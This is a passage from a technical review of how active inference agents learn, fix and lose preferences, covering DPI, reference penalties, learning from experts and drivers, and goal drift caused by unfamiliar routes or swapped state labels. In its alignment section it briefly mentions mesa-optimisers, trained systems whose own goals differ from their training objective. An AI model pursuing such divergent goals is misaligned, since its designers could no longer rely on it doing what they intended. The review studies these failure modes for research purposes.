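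The agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls. When an agent started an episode beside a wall, it stayed there. Sajid and colleagues give three reasons: counts for grey walls accumulated quickly, the room offered few distinct states, and the model predicted the future well. A wall is also the one thing in the room that never changes. This resembles the dark-room problem, although the agents were free to explore the room's floor.

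Agents that learned preferences over scores behaved the same way, which is odd because their scores depended on the floor, not the walls. They may have preferred an unchanging score, and standing still while facing a wall was a side effect.

#### Removing old counts

Sajid and colleagues also gave five agents on the frozen lake a shorter memory by removing old preference counts every five episodes. These agents learned preferences and then unlearned them, even when the map stayed the same. One agent gradually dropped its preference for one state in favour of another. The agents' preferences remained less certain, and the peak in exploration at 50 percent volatility disappeared, leaving a slight, roughly linear relation between volatility and behaviour. Sajid and colleagues describe these agents as consistently exploratory, but that doesn't fit very well with their report that the states the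 agents passed through covered only a small part of the range covered by the long-memory agents.

Removing counts therefore prevented fixation without replacing it with anything. Sajid and colleagues write that without a reward function, designers lose their only clear way to tell the agent what to do, so Pepper would be unsuitable for something like a self-driving car. Using it there would require the agent to learn firm preferences under supervision. They add that a poor generative model could produce preferences that don't match what the agent observes.

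### Dynamic Preference Inference

In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) have the agent infer its changing preferences. In their method, Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), the agent receives several rewards at once, such as for progress, saving energy and fairness, and combines them using weights that add up to one. They assume that the correct weights drift as circumstances change and that the agent never observes them. Their example is a person in a queue who waits patiently at first, then gets hungry and short of time, and finds a reason to cut in.

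A neural network reads the last few states and produces a bell curve for each of several logits z. A softmax converts the logits into weights w. Writing R for the list of returns that the agent estimates for its objectives, the network learns by maximising

β E_q[ w · R ] − D_KL[ q(z) ‖ N(0, I) ]

This is the negative of a variational free energy. The first term is the weighted return, based on the assumption that the agent's recent history is more probable under weights that make that history look successful. The constant β, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the returns affect the weights. The second term penalises departures from a standard bell curve centred on equal weights.

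Suppose two objectives have returns of 2 and 0. Ignoring the spread of the bell curves, the best weights are about 0.70 and 0.30, and if the returns swap, so do the weights. An objective's weight therefore rises and falls with how well it is going compared with the others. This resembles an agent lowering its risk by changing its preferences, since in both cases the agent can improve its score by changing the standard it is scored against.

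Cao and colleagues warn that maximising the weighted return by itself could make the weights oscillate or lead to "gaming" of temporary fluctuations, so they add two further losses. The first is lowest when the weights point in the same direction as the returns. They say this discourages the agent from caring about objectives that are currently unattainable. It is hard to see how this loss prevents gaming, because it too moves weight towards whichever objectives currently have high returns.

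The second loss keeps the network's predicted weights close to the weights the agent uses. The agent chooses those weights by sampling eight candidate sets and taking the one that gives the highest expected weighted return. It then acts using a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update.

#### Tasks and results

In the Queue task, the agent decides at each step whether to wait or cut ahead, while new arrivals, slower service or a loss of energy may disrupt its plans. In the Maze task, it must reach a goal before a deadline. At random moments, the remaining time shrinks by 30 percent, new hazards appear or movement starts to use twice as much energy. The researchers trained ten agents per method and evaluated each over 200 episodes.

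The main baselines use fixed weights, random weights, hand-written schedules, or weights set by a rule for each type of event. An appendix adds three stronger baselines: PPO trained only on total return, PPO trained only on success, and an "oracle" that receives information about events and adjusts its weights by hand-written rules.

| Method | Queue: return | Queue: success | Maze: return | Maze: success |
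|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10% | 16.2 | 1% |
| Weights supplied for each event | −3.5 | 25% | 10.4 | under 1% |
| DPI | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
| PPO trained on return | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | under 1% |
| PPO trained on success | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |
| Oracle | 14.4 | 49% | 40.3 | 63% |

DPI clearly beats the main baselines, and in the Queue task it also earned more than they did in the first eight steps after an event. The paper claims that DPI has a better success rate than the appendix baselines too, but this is wrong by its own figures, since both the oracle and PPO trained on success did better in both tasks. The results were similar for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where DPI succeeded 81 percent of the time, the agent with supplied weights 53 percent and the oracle almost always.

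DPI's main advantage is that it did reasonably well on both return and success. PPO trained on return almost never finished the task, and PPO trained on success finished it but used a lot of time and energy. However, an agent whose one fixed goal was success coped with the changing events at least as often as an agent with drifting preferences, which weakens the argument that an agent must change what it values to handle change. The evaluation also judged return and success by fixed standards throughout.

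The evidence that DPI's weights are meaningful is weaker than the evidence that it performs well. Cao and colleagues show that the weights line up with the rewards, and do so more closely after an event, but one of the training losses produces this kind of alignment. They also describe an episode in which new hazards appear and the agent avoids them more carefully. The main objective seems to favor the opposite change, because hazards bring only penalties. When there are more of them, the return for avoiding hazards falls, and the objective lowers the weight on avoiding them. The caution may come from the policy network, whose input includes the hazards.

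#### How DPI differs from active inference

DPI uses variational free energy to infer the weights, but it isn't an active inference agent. It doesn't compare plans by expected free energy and has no term for the information it might gain. A designer defines progress, fairness and wasted energy in advance, and the agent infers only how much each one matters at the moment.

DPI's preferences can also change faster than Pepper's, because DPI infers new weights at every step from a history of three states, while Pepper's counts accumulate over a lifetime. Long experience therefore can't entrench DPI's preferences. The network that turns circumstances into weights is learned slowly, during training. If training leads it to stop giving weight to fairness whenever time runs short, the agent will abandon fairness each time that happens and return to it when there is enough time again.

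### Tying preferences to a reference

DPI has one safeguard that Pepper lacks, the pull towards equal weights. When Cao and colleagues removed it, agents recovered less well after events. A designer who has a particular preference in mind can use a pull towards that preference instead. This is the penalty λ D_KL[p₀ ‖ p] again, with the designer's preference p₀ as the reference. If the agent's predictions q stay fixed, the resting point p = (q + λp₀) / (1 + λ) can be rearranged as

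p − p₀ = (q − p₀) / (1 + λ)

So the penalty divides the eventual drift by 1 + λ. If an agent stays in the cold room, its preference for warmth falls only to 0.45 when λ is 1 and to 0.73 when λ is 9. The preference stays at that level as long as the room is cold, because the penalty reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it.

The limit holds however cold the environment is. Even if every reading were cold, a λ of 5/3 or more would keep the preference for warmth at 0.5 or above. A designer who mainly wants the agent never to prefer the cold can therefore calculate the λ needed without knowing the agent's environment.

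An agent that stores its preferences as counts can get the same result by forgetting. Instead of letting old counts decay to zero, it lets them decay towards their starting values:

counts ← (1 − f) × counts + f × starting counts + new reading

On average, the counts settle at the starting counts plus q/f. With starting counts of 8 and 2 and f at 0.1, they settle at 9 and 11 in the cold room, which gives a preference of 0.45. The penalty gives the same preference with λ = 1. In general, λ is f times the total of the starting counts. The designer can therefore use f to set the length of the agent's memory, then use the starting counts to set the strength of the reference.

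Gijsen and colleagues use this kind of decay for beliefs, for the modest reason that very small counts can make the computation unstable. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* calls a related approach Stabilized Forgetting, in which a forgetting factor balances past data against a fixed prior. For preferences the difference between the two kinds of decay is large, as the average preference for warmth in the cold room shows:

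| Rule | Starting counts | After 100 readings | After 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every count | 8 and 2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Keep every count | 800 and 200 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Forget a tenth, towards zero | 8 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Forget a tenth, towards the starting counts | 8 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Forget a tenth, towards the starting counts | 72 and 18 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Large starting counts appear to work as well as a strong penalty after 100 readings, but 10,000 readings outweigh them. Those readings also slow recovery. If the heating came back after those 10,000 readings and 80 percent of new readings were warm, the agent would need more than 12,000 new readings to become indifferent again.

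A reference can also free an agent from a habit it learned under worse conditions. Suppose the agent that chooses between staying in the cold room and moving next door has a precision γ of 4. If someone locks it in until its preference for warmth drops to about 0.1 and then unlocks the door, without a penalty it mostly stays put, and its preference stays near 0.11. Adding a penalty when the door opens removes this resting point if λ is above about 0.07. With λ at 0.1, the preference eventually climbs to 0.68, but if the agent forgets 1 percent of its counts per reading, it takes about 1,300 readings, on the average path, to reach 0.5. With λ at 1 and a forgetting rate of 10 percent, it passes 0.5 after about twelve readings. A reference also keeps the two-room agent visiting both rooms, because if its counts decay towards 8 and 2 instead of zero, neither room ever loses all its counts.

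All of this assumes that the reference is worth preserving, because the penalty resists correction as much as it resists drift. If the designer assigned 0.8 to the wrong outcome, then with λ at 9 the agent's preferences can move only a tenth of the way towards the values that better evidence would support. Also, λ controls only the preferences, so an agent whose preferences never move can still start pursuing something different when its beliefs change.

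## How can preferences be learned from experts, rewards and human behaviour?

A penalty can keep an agent's preferences close to a reference, but someone has to supply a good one. Researchers have taken it from experts performing a task, a numerical reward, or recordings of ordinary people.

### Experts

Shin and colleagues start from a similarity between expected free energy and the value functions of reinforcement learning. A value function is the total reward that an agent can expect from a given state onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation: if the agent acts optimally, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the value of the state that follows. Shin and colleagues replace the usual list of policies with a network that gives a probability for each action in each state, and show that G then splits in the same way:

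G(s) = min over actions of E[ −R + G(s′) ]

R = ln p̃(o′) + ln [ q(s′|o′) / p(s′|s, a) ]

Here a is the action, s′ and o′ are the next state and observation, and p̃ is the preference distribution. The first part of R is the log preference for what the agent sees. The second is the epistemic value, which is large when an observation greatly changes the agent's belief about the state. On average, these are the same two parts of G as in the cold room example, with the signs reversed. Expected free energy is therefore a negative value function, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can learn it without comparing every possible plan.

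The agent still needs p̃. Designers often centre a bell curve on the goal and use it at every step, which Shin and colleagues call a global preference. This works badly for the mountain car, which has to back away from the goal before it can reach it. Shin and colleagues instead use gradient descent to train a network to predict an expert's next observation from the current one. At every step, the agent prefers to see what the network predicts the expert would have seen next. This applies the rule of copying a person's outcomes separately to each situation.

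Training has two stages. The preference network learns first and then stays fixed. The agent then acts in the environment, trains its encoder, decoder and transition network on what it observes, and moves its estimate of G towards the cost of the latest step plus the G of the next state. It learns from a mixture of its own experience and the expert's. (The paper's pseudocode has the agent choose the action with the highest G, which contradicts the derivation and is presumably a slip.)

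The experiments used 5,000 pairs of observations and three standard control tasks: mountain car, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum). Shin and colleagues plotted the average scores from 50 runs as learning curves. With a global preference, agents learned very little in mountain car and learned more slowly in CartPole. Training on the expert's experience as well as the agent's own improved performance in mountain car and Acrobot but slightly reduced it in CartPole, where the agent never goes far from its starting position anyway. Removing the epistemic value made no significant difference, probably because the agent could already learn where to go from the expert data and had little need to explore.

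They also compared the method with two established ways of learning from experts. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions, did about as well as the method in mountain car and Acrobot and better in CartPole. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, did worse in mountain car and CartPole, needed many more episodes, and failed to learn Acrobot. The comparison is a little unfair to this second method, because the original algorithm required the researchers to divide a continuous world into discrete states. On these tasks, the learned preferences clearly beat hand-written ones but not behaviour cloning.

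Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed because many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Shin and colleagues claim that their reward removes this ambiguity. It gives a single answer because the expert's observations have only one set of frequencies, but what the expert observed can differ from what they preferred. If an expert leaves the cold room nine times in ten, 64 percent of the readings are "warm", so the agent learns a preference of 0.64 for "warm". With that preference and a precision of 1, the agent would leave only 65 percent of the time. Shin and colleagues' agents avoid this problem because they take the best-scoring action except when exploring at random.

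The method also teaches agents to treat an expert's means as ends. The mountain-car agent learns to prefer backing up the hill because the expert had to. If the car had a stronger engine, the expert would drive straight to the top, but the agent would still prefer to see itself going backwards first.

### Rewards

If nobody can demonstrate the task but somebody can say when it has succeeded, the agent can learn its preferences from a reward. Noel, van Hoof and Millidge (2021), in *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule*, did this with a small network that estimates the utility U of each observation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Utility here is a scaled sum of the rewards that may follow. When a reward arrives, the agent uses the Bellman equation to work out what the utilities along its recent path should have been, and reduces

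( U(o) − Bellman target )²

by gradient descent. It repeats the update 15 times so that information spreads back along the path, and takes bigger steps for stronger rewards.

When the agent plans, it uses 1 − U in place of the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, so it has no explicit preference distribution. Noel and colleagues justify the substitution by arguing that the two quantities have roughly the same high and low points, but they don't prove this.

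They tested this in a continuous version of mountain car, with 30 agents of each type and a limit of 200 simulation steps. The fastest route to the goal takes about 70 steps. Agents with a fixed preference for the goal succeeded when they planned 90 steps ahead but failed when they planned only 60. Agents that learned their preferences found near-optimal routes with planning horizons shorter than 70 steps, because they had learned to prefer the right intermediate positions. Training took about three minutes on one processor core.

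The same experiments show that mountain car is a weak test of learned preferences. When Noel and colleagues removed the preferences and left only curiosity, the agents still solved the task, because the goal is also the rarest observation. With preferences alone, the agents almost never reached the goal. When they first had a few episodes with both, some went on to succeed and others never learned useful preferences. Agents that learn preferences from rewards therefore also need curiosity to find the rewards. The researchers say it is unclear whether their method would work for other problems or for complex inputs such as images.

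Paul, Sajid and colleagues explain in *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) why intermediate preferences save so much planning. With eight possible actions and a horizon of 15 steps, an agent has about 35 trillion plans to compare. A more sophisticated planner, which also considers how it would react to each future observation, would need about 3.5 × 10⁴³ calculations in a world of 100 states. In their small-grid example, an agent that prefers only the goal has to plan the whole eight-step route, but one whose preferences rise towards the goal can reach it by planning four steps ahead.

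Paul and colleagues learn graded preferences with Z-learning, a method from control theory. Z-learning usually gives each state a desirability score. After every step, the agent moves the score of the state it left towards exp(reward) times the score of the state it reached. If every step carries the same penalty, desirability falls by a constant factor with each additional step from the goal. Dividing the scores by their total gives a preference distribution. Paul and colleagues also propose another way to solve the planning problem, in which the agent prefers only the goal state and plans backwards from it. The computation then grows only linearly with the number of steps, states and actions. A designer who can use backward planning may not need learned preferences.

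Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that rewards in reinforcement learning belong to the environment, whereas an active inference agent would pursue its preferences in any environment. Preferences learned from rewards fall between the two, because the agent can carry them into an environment without rewards, but they include whatever was useful in the environment where it learned them.

### Combining experts with rewards

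More recent robotics research uses a few demonstrations to get the agent started and a sparse reward to tell it which of its own attempts succeeded. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *R-AIF*, train a preference network that looks at the current camera image and predicts a desirable next state. It learns from the loss

max(0, sign ρ) × D_KL[ q(s|o) ‖ p(s|previous s) ] − ρ × similarity( preferred state, actual state )

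ρ is the score for each moment of an episode, assigned after the episode ends. In a successful episode, ρ is highest when the robot reaches its goal and lower for earlier moments. In a failed episode, ρ is negative, and most negative at the end. Training moves the preferred states towards what the robot did when ρ is positive and away from it when ρ is negative. The KL term, which applies only to successful episodes, trains the network to predict the next preferred state. A blocked gradient prevents this loss from changing the robot's model of the world, so the preferences adapt to its perception and not the reverse.

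The robot then learns to choose actions that earn reward and bring it close to the preferred states. Unlike the usual G, R-AIF's version penalises information gain about the model's parameters, though R-AIF separately rewards visits to states where the next step is hard to predict.

Nguyen and colleagues tested R-AIF on mountain car and 15 simulated robot tasks, with four runs of each. Its success rate was higher than that of DreamerV3, a strong model-based reinforcement learning agent, in nine tasks and the same in the other seven. The largest gap was in opening a door in the robosuite simulator, where R-AIF always succeeded and DreamerV3 never did. But R-AIF had about 6 to 40 episodes of expert data for each task, while DreamerV3 apparently had to find its first successes by chance, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from the preference network.

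A follow-up from an overlapping group corrected this. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, gave every method the same five expert episodes per task. Their agent, MYOE ("master your own expertise"), minimises a free energy with two added terms for preferences:

m × { D_KL[ q(s_pref|o) ‖ p(s_pref|previous s_pref, goal) ] + distance( s_pref, s ) }

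The switch m is 1 when the moment belongs to a successful episode, whether the expert's or the agent's own, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the standard training bound, these added terms change the preferences, but only through m, which depends on how the designer defines success.

The 2026 experiments covered 32 simulated tasks with four runs each. Averaging the published success rates over all the tasks gives:

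| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| MYOE | 88% |
| DreamerV3 with behaviour cloning | 52% |
| Behaviour cloning on expert episodes and the agent's own successes, three versions | 34% to 44% |
| PPO with adversarial imitation | 10% |
| PPO with behaviour cloning | 7% |

MYOE did at least as well as DreamerV3 with cloning in every task and better in 25 of them. Its success rate was still low in some tasks, such as inserting a peg (8 percent) and kicking a ball into a goal (30 percent). The margins were smaller on two robot arms. In block picking, MYOE succeeded 89 percent of the time and the next best method 81 percent. In a reaching task, it succeeded 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for PPO with cloning.

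It is less clear that the "preference regret" in the title accounts for this success. The agent predicts a reward r for its own imagined future and a reward r_pref for the preferred one, and it maximises

r − (r_pref − r) + a small bonus for uncertainty

This equals 2r − r_pref plus the bonus. In the paper's formulation, the preferred imagined future doesn't depend on the agent's imagined actions, so subtracting r_pref doesn't change which action is best. The agent therefore maximizes twice the ordinary reward plus the bonus. The learned preferences may help mainly because the policy network receives the preferred state as an input, which indicates where to go next.

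In both robot designs, the designer still decides what counts as success, and the agent receives the reward directly. The agent mostly learns which intermediate states are good. This is useful for a robot arm, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of finding out what people want when nobody has written it down.

### Recorded human behaviour

In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) tried to infer what drivers want and believe from how they follow the car ahead, without stated goals or reward scores to learn from. The data came from drone footage of a 175-metre stretch of highway in China. After removing lane changes and merges, the researchers had 1,254 recordings averaging 14 seconds each, or about five hours of driving.

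The model driver observes the distance to the car ahead, the relative speed, and how quickly the image of that car is growing. It sorts these observations into a limited number of hidden states and updates its belief about the current state by Bayes' rule. It then picks one of 15 levels of acceleration or braking using a softmax of −G. The preferred states (C in the earlier notation) and the transition probabilities (B) are lists of logits learned from the recordings. A flexible neural network models what the driver observes in each state.

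The usual loss for fitting a policy to recordings is

−Σ ln π( recorded action | everything observed and done so far )

which Wei and colleagues write out for the behaviour-cloning networks that they use for comparison. When π comes from an active inference agent, the gradient of this loss runs back through the agent's planning and reaches the preferences, and it runs through the beliefs as well. A mistake in predicting when someone brakes can change what the model thinks the driver wants, what it thinks the driver expects, or both.

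The fitted model predicted acceleration significantly better than the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula with a desired speed and a desired gap. It was about as accurate as the cloning networks in three of four evaluations. Its advantage over those networks is that a person can inspect it. Wei and colleagues found that the learned distributions agreed with theories of driver behaviour, and that plots of them helped trace and correct errors caused by sparse data.

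But a model can predict behaviour accurately without having found the right preferences. A driver who keeps a long gap may like long gaps, or may be content with short ones but expect the car ahead to brake suddenly. Wei and colleagues deliberately allow for drivers with wrong beliefs about the road, which is realistic, but it means the fitting procedure can attribute the same braking to either preferences or beliefs.

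### Why behaviour doesn't settle what somebody wants

In the cold room, the odds of moving depend on

ln [ P(move) / P(stay) ] = γ × ( G_stay − G_move )

If a person moves three times in four, we learn only that the right-hand side is about 1.1. Each row of the table describes someone who would leave the room with probability 0.75. The last column gives their chance of picking the warm room if they could choose between a room they know is warm and one they know is cold.

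| Precision γ | Belief that next door is warm | Preference for warmth | Chance of picking a known warm room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The person in the third row slightly prefers the cold. They leave because they are curious about the other room and act firmly on small differences. The person in the last row badly wants warmth but doubts that the other room is warm. An assistant that had only watched them leave couldn't tell them apart and might offer either one the wrong room.

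The known rooms help because they remove curiosity and doubt from the choice. The log odds are then 0.8 γ ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the preference for warmth. If the person's belief about next door is also known, the two choice probabilities determine γ and x. Telling the first row from the second means distinguishing 0.75 from 0.67, which takes well over a hundred choices.

Two choices aren't enough when the belief is unknown. Someone with a precision of about 1.5, a belief of 0.5 and a preference of 0.71 would answer both questions exactly as the person in the first row does. To rule out that possibility, one would have to learn the belief separately, for example by asking the person to bet on what the sensor next door will read.

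All of this assumes that people value information exactly as much as G implies, so that the information term provides a fixed scale for measuring preferences. If curiosity has its own weight, that weight is a fourth unknown, and estimating it requires observing another kind of choice, such as whether to pay for a look through the door.

Fitting methods usually avoid the problem by assuming values for some parameters. Wei and colleagues' driver model has no separate precision, which amounts to setting γ to 1, so a careless driver would appear to have weak preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because many rewards can fit the same behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several criteria that others have used to choose one, such as making the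 fewest additional assumptions about the expert. These criteria select a single reward, but it isn't necessarily the one the person has.

Another remedy is to collect a different kind of data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe methods in which an expert sees two trajectories and says which is better. Mistaken forecasts are less likely to affect the answer when the trajectories are finished, because the expert can see how things turned out, but the comparisons still don't determine the precision.

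They aim to learn what each of several named values means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it. They tested their algorithms in two simulated settings, a firefighting scenario and a choice of routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They report that correlations among the values in the route setting make it harder to learn how people weigh them. If the fast route is usually also the comfortable one, a driver's choice of that route reveals little about whether speed or comfort matters to them. None of this work uses active inference, but it shows that the problem remains when preferences take the form of rewards.

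The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. A traffic simulator needs drivers who brake at the right moments, so any row of the table is adequate as long as conditions stay the same. The ambiguity matters when conditions change, because the rows then give different predictions, or when somebody wants to act on the person's behalf.

### Two proposals for aligned agents

Two proposals for building AI systems that share or respect human values rely on active inference agents that learn preferences. Both are theoretical, and neither includes an experiment in which an agent learned a person's values and then acted on them.

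*Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment*, by Safron and co-authors, addresses both outer alignment, which means giving a system the right objective, and inner alignment, which means making sure the trained system pursues it. Many safety researchers worry that training could produce a "mesa-optimiser", a system with goals of its own that differ from its training objective. Safron and co-authors see an opportunity in this. They suggest that an agent that models itself and other people, and repeatedly selects policies and learns from the results, could develop something like a personality, with stable goals that suit both itself and others. They also argue that intelligence and values are closely linked in active inference agents, which would make a highly capable agent less likely to have inhuman goals.

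The entanglement claim looks weak for the agents described so far. A designer could reverse the cold-room agent's preference for warmth without making its forecasts less accurate. Entanglement is more plausible when an agent learns its preferences from experience, but the frozen-lake agent learned that way and came to prefer the hole. The proposal is more convincing as an account of how people acquire values, since children learn theirs partly by understanding and imitating others. For artificial agents, it would need a demonstration that the process reliably leads to good values, including when an agent's early experience is bad.

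*Possible principles for aligned structure learning agents*, a 2024 roadmap by Da Costa and co-authors, proposes that an agent should learn a good model of the world that includes a good model of people's preferences. To do this, the agent needs structure learning, which means discovering what kinds of things exist and how they are connected, instead of only filling in the numbers in a designer's model. It also needs theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and want. The paper illustrates this with a mathematical sketch of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which an agent acts cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others.

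This approach has a clear advantage over copying a person's outcomes because it models beliefs and wants separately. An agent that knew someone had stayed in the cold because the door was jammed wouldn't conclude that they liked the cold. But the ambiguity in the table above remains, and a richer model of the person makes it worse, since each additional belief is another possible explanation for their behaviour.

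Caution may help with this. Suppose an assistant considers all five rows possible and can raise the share of "warm" readings from 10 to 90 percent by heating the room. By each person's own log preferences, the person in the last row gains 3.3 nats from heating and the person in the third row loses only 0.13. A cautious assistant can therefore turn on the heating without knowing which person it is helping. But this only works if one of the rows describes the real person. None of them would describe somebody who had a fever or was worried about the bill, so the assistant would be weighing the wrong preferences.

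## Can the agent's goals change while its preference parameters stay fixed?

A designer who is happy with an agent's preferences can freeze them by fixing C. But the agent usually keeps learning A and B, and it uses both to work out which policies will satisfy those preferences. The designer often wants this learning to change the agent's plans, for example when the agent learns that the room next door has lost its heating. However, it can also lead the agent to pursue something nobody intended, even though C hasn't changed.

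### Unfamiliar routes

The maze experiment by Torresan and colleagues shows how an agent's goals can change while its preference parameters stay fixed. The agent starts in the top left corner of an open three-by-three grid, and its goal is the bottom right corner. It can see which tile it is on but has to learn B, which describes where its moves lead. Each episode allows four moves, each in one of four directions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 policies. Only the six with two moves right and two moves down, in any order, reach the goal.

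Ten agents trained for 200 episodes with each of four kinds of preference. The preferences were either hard or soft, and had either one target for the whole episode or a separate target for each step. Soft preferences declined with distance from the target.

| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, a target for each step | Every agent succeeded in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, a target for each step | Occasional failures continued after the main learning phase ended at about episode 17 |
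| Soft, one target | Success fell sharply near episode 50, then recovered to at least 60 percent of agents in most episodes |
| Hard, one target | The same pattern with a smaller fall, but slightly fewer successes overall |

Agents with one target spent 15 percent of their time on the goal tile when their preferences were soft and 14.2 percent when they were hard. The maximum is 20 percent, because an agent can be on the goal only at the last of an episode's five steps. The agents therefore reached the goal in about 75 and 71 percent of episodes, respectively.

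The agents with one target made mistakes because some unfamiliar failing routes had lower risk than the successful ones. To see why, write the two parts of risk as

risk = −H(q) − Σ q ln p

where H(q) is the entropy of the forecast. The first term is a discount for uncertainty. On nine tiles it can reach ln 9, or 2.20 nats per step, whatever the preferences are.

Suppose the preferences give the target tile a probability of 0.92 and every other tile 0.01. The agent adds up the risk of all four moves:

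| Route | One target | A target for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Known to reach the goal, through every intermediate target | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar, all nine tiles equally likely at each step | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Known to miss every target | 18.4 | 18.4 |

With one target, even the best known route spends three of its four steps on tiles the agent doesn't want, and the agent is certain of this. The agent prefers the unfamiliar route because that route might put it on the goal at any step, and because of the discount. With a target for each step, the known route matches the preferences at every step and scores much better than the unfamiliar one.

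Torresan and colleagues suggest soft preferences to limit the problem. Their results are mixed, since the fall near episode 50 was deeper with soft preferences, and the formula gives little reason to expect an improvement. If preferences fall by a factor of e with each tile of distance from the goal, the known route scores 9.3 and the unfamiliar one 2.5, a slightly larger gap than before. Soft targets for each step have a different drawback. Each move in this maze has only one possible result, and a forecast that is certain of one outcome cannot match a target spread over several. The risk of every policy settled between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear difference between routes that reached the goal and routes that didn't.

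Two things kept the agents from failing more often. First, they also score each policy by its variational free energy, which was high for routes with such vague forecasts. Second, they take the action with the largest total probability across the policies that recommend it, rather than following the single most probable policy. The six successful routes all begin by moving right or down, so their combined probability usually exceeded that of a failing route that was more probable than any one of them. In some episodes, the wrong action still had a slightly larger total.

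Torresan and colleagues see an implicit drive to explore here. That seems right, because on a fully visible grid H(q) equals the information the agent expects to get by seeing where it ends up. But G already has a separate term for learning about B, so it rewards the same ignorance twice. The drive weakens to some extent as the agent tries routes and learns where they lead. For some agents, the failing routes became less probable from about episode 160. In a world with far more routes than the agent could try, it might always find another unfamiliar one.

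A designer can detect this by logging the two terms of risk separately. If a policy ranks first only because of the entropy term, H(q), the agent is choosing it because it doesn't know what the policy will lead to. Setting a target for each step prevents the problem, but someone has to know a good route in advance. In the experiment, agents given these targets also learned less about the rest of the maze.

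### Swapped labels

Torresan and colleagues defined preferences over states whose meaning was fixed, because the agent could see its tile. In the cold room, the temperature is hidden, and state 1 means "warm" only because the designer wrote A that way. If an agent learns A and B from scratch, its states are numbered but the data don't show which number goes with which temperature.

Suppose two copies of an agent learn from the same experience but number the hidden states in opposite orders. The second copy has the columns of A, the rows and columns of B, and its beliefs about the state swapped relative to the first. Every sum over hidden states then has the same terms in a different order, so both copies make the same forecasts and have exactly the same F.

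Now give both copies a preference of 0.8 for state 1 and 0.2 for state 2, and let them measure risk over states:

| | Risk of staying | Risk of moving | Probability of moving at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 is warm | 1.61 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| State 1 is cold | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The second copy would rather stay in the cold, although it understands the building as well as the first and has the same C.

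More data wouldn't settle which hidden state is which. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of three consecutive observations determines how hidden states change and what observations they produce, but only up to a swap of labels. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) describes a worse problem in models where the agent also acts. If two hidden states produce the same observations, a model can mix them in ways that no relabelling describes, without changing the probability of any sequence of observations. For example, if the sensor cannot distinguish an empty warm room from an occupied one, a preference for the occupied room could attach to a blend of the two.

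A trained agent is unlikely to swap its labels on its own. A swap in small steps would have to pass through a point where the two columns of A are equal, and F would be high there because the readings would not help the agent distinguish the two states. The danger arises when someone writes the preferences before the agent has learned its states, or retrains the model and keeps the old C. If the starting counts are the same for both states, the labels are assigned at random, and half of such agents will end up preferring the cold.

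A swap is the simplest case of what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces the model whose states its goal refers to. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms.

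De Blanc works with models that have a transition matrix for each action (B) and an output matrix (A). He looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, a program also needs a second map from old states to new ones. The program translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back. The maps are good if this prediction is close to the new model's own, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The program applies the same test in reverse and to the observations.

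De Blanc's example is an agent that believes a corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five places. The search got stuck in several local optima, but the best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent would therefore still want to stand at the right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

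He also requires that φ not depend on labels, so if two models differ only in their labels, φ should undo the relabelling. This requirement matters for agents that learn their states, because retraining can produce a relabelled copy of a model without anybody choosing it. He notes that the requirement may seem irrelevant, since nobody needs to replace a model with an identical one.

Active inference complicates this because C is a probability distribution and its logarithm is a utility function. Suppose the agent discovers that "warm" covers two states, mild and hot, and φ maps both to warm. If the agent translates utilities, as de Blanc does, mild and hot each keep four times the weight of cold, which gives (0.44, 0.44, 0.11) for mild, hot and cold. If it divides the probability instead, it gets (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The first rule raises the total preference for warmth from 0.8 to 0.89, and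 the second halves the preference for a hot room relative to a cold one. Which rule matches the designer's intent can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

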